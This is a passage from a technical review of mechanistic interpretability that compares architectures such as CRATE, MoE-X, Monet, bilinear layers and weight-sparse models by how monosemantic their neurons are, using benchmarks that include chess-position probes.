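CRATE scored higher than GPT-2 at every depth tested except one layer, where GPT-2 did better. At 12 layers, CRATE had a clear lead only on random texts. Random texts contain few of a unit's strongest activations, so this measure is the most relevant to SoLU's problem with weak activations. But all the scores are low, which means the explanations predicted the activations poorly in both models.

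CRATE had a higher loss than GPT-2, though the 12-layer version had only about two thirds as many parameters. Bai and Ma checked whether poor performance itself makes units easier to explain. A half-trained CRATE model was less interpretable than the finished one, which is evidence against this. Sparse autoencoders trained on GPT-2 scored higher than CRATE on the shorter excerpts but lower on the two measures with longer texts, so whether building sparsity in scores better than adding it afterwards depends on the test.

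### Chess positions as an answer key

In *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable*, Yang, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) compared architectures by training eight-layer models on written records of chess games. They used chess because a position, unlike English text, has properties that anyone can list and check, such as which piece stands on which square. *Coverage* measures how well the best single unit detects each property, averaged over the properties. *Reconstruction* measures how well the position can be recovered from the units together.

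MoE-X changes an ordinary mixture of experts in two ways. The experts use ReLU, and the router favours experts that are likely to have few active neurons. Counting active neurons directly would require running every expert, which routing is meant to avoid, so the router estimates the count from the average and spread of each expert's weights.

| Layer | Reconstruction | Coverage | Validation loss |
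|---|---|---|---|
| MoE-X | 0.840 | 0.428 | 0.211 |
| Ordinary mixture of experts | 0.734 | 0.424 | 0.212 |
| GeLU | 0.608 | 0.356 | 0.213 |
| ReLU | 0.581 | 0.312 | 0.215 |
| Monet, better version | 0.528 | 0.312 | 0.210 |
| PEER | 0.426 | 0.323 | 0.214 |
| GEGLU | 0.394 | 0.255 | 0.209 |
| SoLU | 0.343 | 0.306 | 0.216 |

SoLU did worse than GeLU on both measures, which is a poor result for an activation function meant to align features with neurons. The result doesn't contradict the 2022 ratings, which came from larger models trained on text.

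Switching to a mixture of experts produced most of the improvement in coverage. MoE-X added almost nothing to coverage but raised reconstruction substantially, mainly through its ReLU experts. The mixtures had 16,384 neurons in the layer, compared with 4,096 in the GeLU model, although the number of parameters active at once was the same. A larger pool is more likely to contain a good unit for each property, so some of the gain in coverage may come just from having more neurons. That gain would still be useful if the extra neurons require few extra resources.

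*Monet* (Park, Ahn and colleagues, 2025) is another mixture-of-experts design that aims for monosemantic units. It incorporates sparse dictionary learning into pretraining instead of fitting a dictionary afterwards. It has 262,144 experts per layer, and its parameter count grows with the square root of the number of experts, so four times as many experts need only about twice as many parameters. Park, Ahn and colleagues report that it maintains model performance. In the chess test, it had a low loss but was less interpretable than the GeLU model.

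Yang and colleagues suspect that Monet and PEER prevent their experts from working independently by building many scores from a few shared ones. Schug's gate builds its scores the same way, and Schug found that neurons with a shared score tend to be active together. Of the designs in the table, PEER is the most similar to Schug's layer. The small factual-recall study is not enough evidence that the layer's individual neurons would do well on chess.

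MoE-X did better on ordinary text as well. Its small version had a perplexity of 19.4 on web text, compared with 22.8 for GPT-2, though it used 180 million parameters per token, compared with GPT-2's 124 million. Yang and colleagues tested explanations of 1,000 random units, using examples from each tenth of the unit's activation range. The small version scored about as well as a sparse autoencoder on GPT-2, and the medium version scored better.

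Interpretable neurons may not require special training. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) tests how many neurons a simple classifier needs to detect a concept in existing mixture-of-experts models. One neuron was often nearly enough, while dense models usually needed several. This is encouraging for models in practical use, but a neuron that detects a concept well in a labelled dataset could still respond to something the dataset doesn't contain.

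### Analysing a layer without its neurons

Yang and colleagues include GEGLU in their comparison as a relative of bilinear layers, which multiply two linear maps of the input together. GEGLU isn't truly bilinear because it applies GeLU to one of the maps before multiplying. Its chess scores were poor, but they don't measure how easily a layer's weights can be analysed, which is part of the reason for using a bilinear layer. Lee Sharkey proposed bilinear layers for interpretability in 2023, and later work by Michael Pearce and others focused on this analysis.

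Without an activation function, a layer's output in any chosen direction $u$ is a quadratic function of its input:

$$u \cdot W_{\text{out}}\big((W_1x)\odot(W_2x)\big) = x^{T}Q_u\,x = \sum_i \lambda_i\,(v_i \cdot x)^2$$

The symbol $\odot$ denotes multiplying two vectors coordinate by coordinate. $Q_u$ is a symmetric matrix that we can compute from the weights, and $v_i$ and $\lambda_i$ are its eigenvectors and eigenvalues. Each eigenvector is an input direction that raises or lowers the output, depending on the sign of its eigenvalue.

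A layer can compute $x_1x_2$ with one neuron that multiplies the two inputs, or with two neurons that compute $(x_1+x_2)^2/4$ and $-(x_1-x_2)^2/4$, which add up to the same product. Either way, $Q_u$ has the eigenvectors (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2, with eigenvalues of ½ and −½. The analysis therefore depends on what the layer computes, not on how its neurons divide the computation, so it doesn't need to use the layer's privileged basis.

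The method requires a meaningful output direction $u$ to start from. The eigenvectors for one output are also perpendicular, whereas features in superposition aren't. If an output depends on five features arranged in a pentagon, two eigenvectors can't match all five. The method makes the layer's arithmetic easier to inspect, but it doesn't by itself recover the features.

### Training against monosemantic neurons

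In *Learning Towards Emergence*, Wang, Di and colleagues (2025) take the opposite approach and suppress monosemantic neurons during pretraining, hoping to improve the models. They suspect that these neurons limit performance, because such neurons seem to become less prominent as models grow. They looked for this trend in Pythia, a family of language models, using 1,000 random neurons at each of six sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For texts labelled by language, source or programming language, neurons in larger models responded less distinctively to their best-matching label.

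To find monosemantic neurons without labels, Wang and colleagues score each activation $z$ by how unusual it is for that neuron:

$$\phi(z) = \frac{(z-\bar z)^2}{S^2}$$

Here $\bar z$ and $S^2$ are the mean and variance of the neuron's activations. Their method penalises activations with high scores. They trained models with 70 million, 410 million and 2.8 billion parameters and report that it was effective.

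The score mostly measures how rarely a neuron is active, and a rarely active neuron isn't necessarily monosemantic. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 10 on 1% of inputs and zero otherwise. Its active inputs score 99, whether they all concern Python or come from five unrelated topics. The score falls to 9 if the neuron fires on 10% of inputs, and to 1 if it fires on half of them. So any benefit from the method could come from making neurons active more often.

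That would fit the cross-entropy argument, in which a layer with too few neurons does best when each is active on many inputs. It doesn't follow that monosemantic neurons hurt performance in general, since the ordinary mixture of experts in the chess test had more interpretable units than the GeLU model and a slightly lower loss. The decline with size in Pythia is also only a correlation. Larger models may replace a general Python neuron with several that respond to particular kinds of Python code, each of which would match the broad label less well.

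### Where SoLU fell short

SoLU's benefit shrank in the largest model, its LayerNorm could restore features that raters barely saw, and the measure of its interpretability relied on strong activations. Later designs improve on some of these problems, but none has convincingly solved them all.

| Design | Largest interpretability test | Effect of size | Evidence on weak activations |
|---|---|---|---|
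| Linear neurons | Four layers | Unknown | None for single neurons |
| Weight-sparse | Tens of millions of nonzero weights | Better with more width | Some units checked on all training data |
| CRATE | 81 million parameters | Lead over GPT-2 shrinks after three layers | Random texts |
| MoE-X | 555 million active parameters | Medium version better than small | Whole activation range |

All these models are much smaller than the 50-billion-parameter SoLU model. MoE-X has the best evidence on weak activations, but its text models come in only two sizes.

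CRATE, MoE-X and Schug's layer have no normalisation between their units and the output matrix, so nothing can amplify a weak activation as SoLU's LayerNorm could. A feature can still be spread over several active units. Schug's layer activates 128 neurons at once, easily enough for this, and Gao and colleagues found such spreading even with very sparse weights. Schug also leaves attention unchanged, so any features that only attention uses remain outside the readable units.

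The designs deal differently with the cross-entropy objection. Bilinear analysis avoids it by not requiring monosemantic neurons. CRATE has as many units per layer as GPT-2 and doesn't relieve the shortage of neurons behind the objection. Mixtures of experts and Schug's layer relieve it by adding neurons. Each gate in Schug's layer selects eight neurons at once. The shared scores rule out most sets of eight, but many remain, so the layer can have more distinguishable states than neurons. But a feature could also correspond to a combination of neurons, which would bring back superposition.

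Weight-sparse training comes closest to an answer because it limits connections rather than neurons. In the earlier example, four equally common features are each followed by their own token. A neuron that fires on A and B needs two connections to read the features and two to promote their tokens, and the loss is 0.69. Two neurons, one for A and one for B, also need four connections in total, but they lower the loss to 0.35. Minimising cross-entropy therefore favours the monosemantic solution when neurons are plentiful and connections are limited. Gao and colleagues, whose models have thousands of units per layer, suggest that widening them towards the millions found in large sparse autoencoders might remove the remaining polysemantic units.
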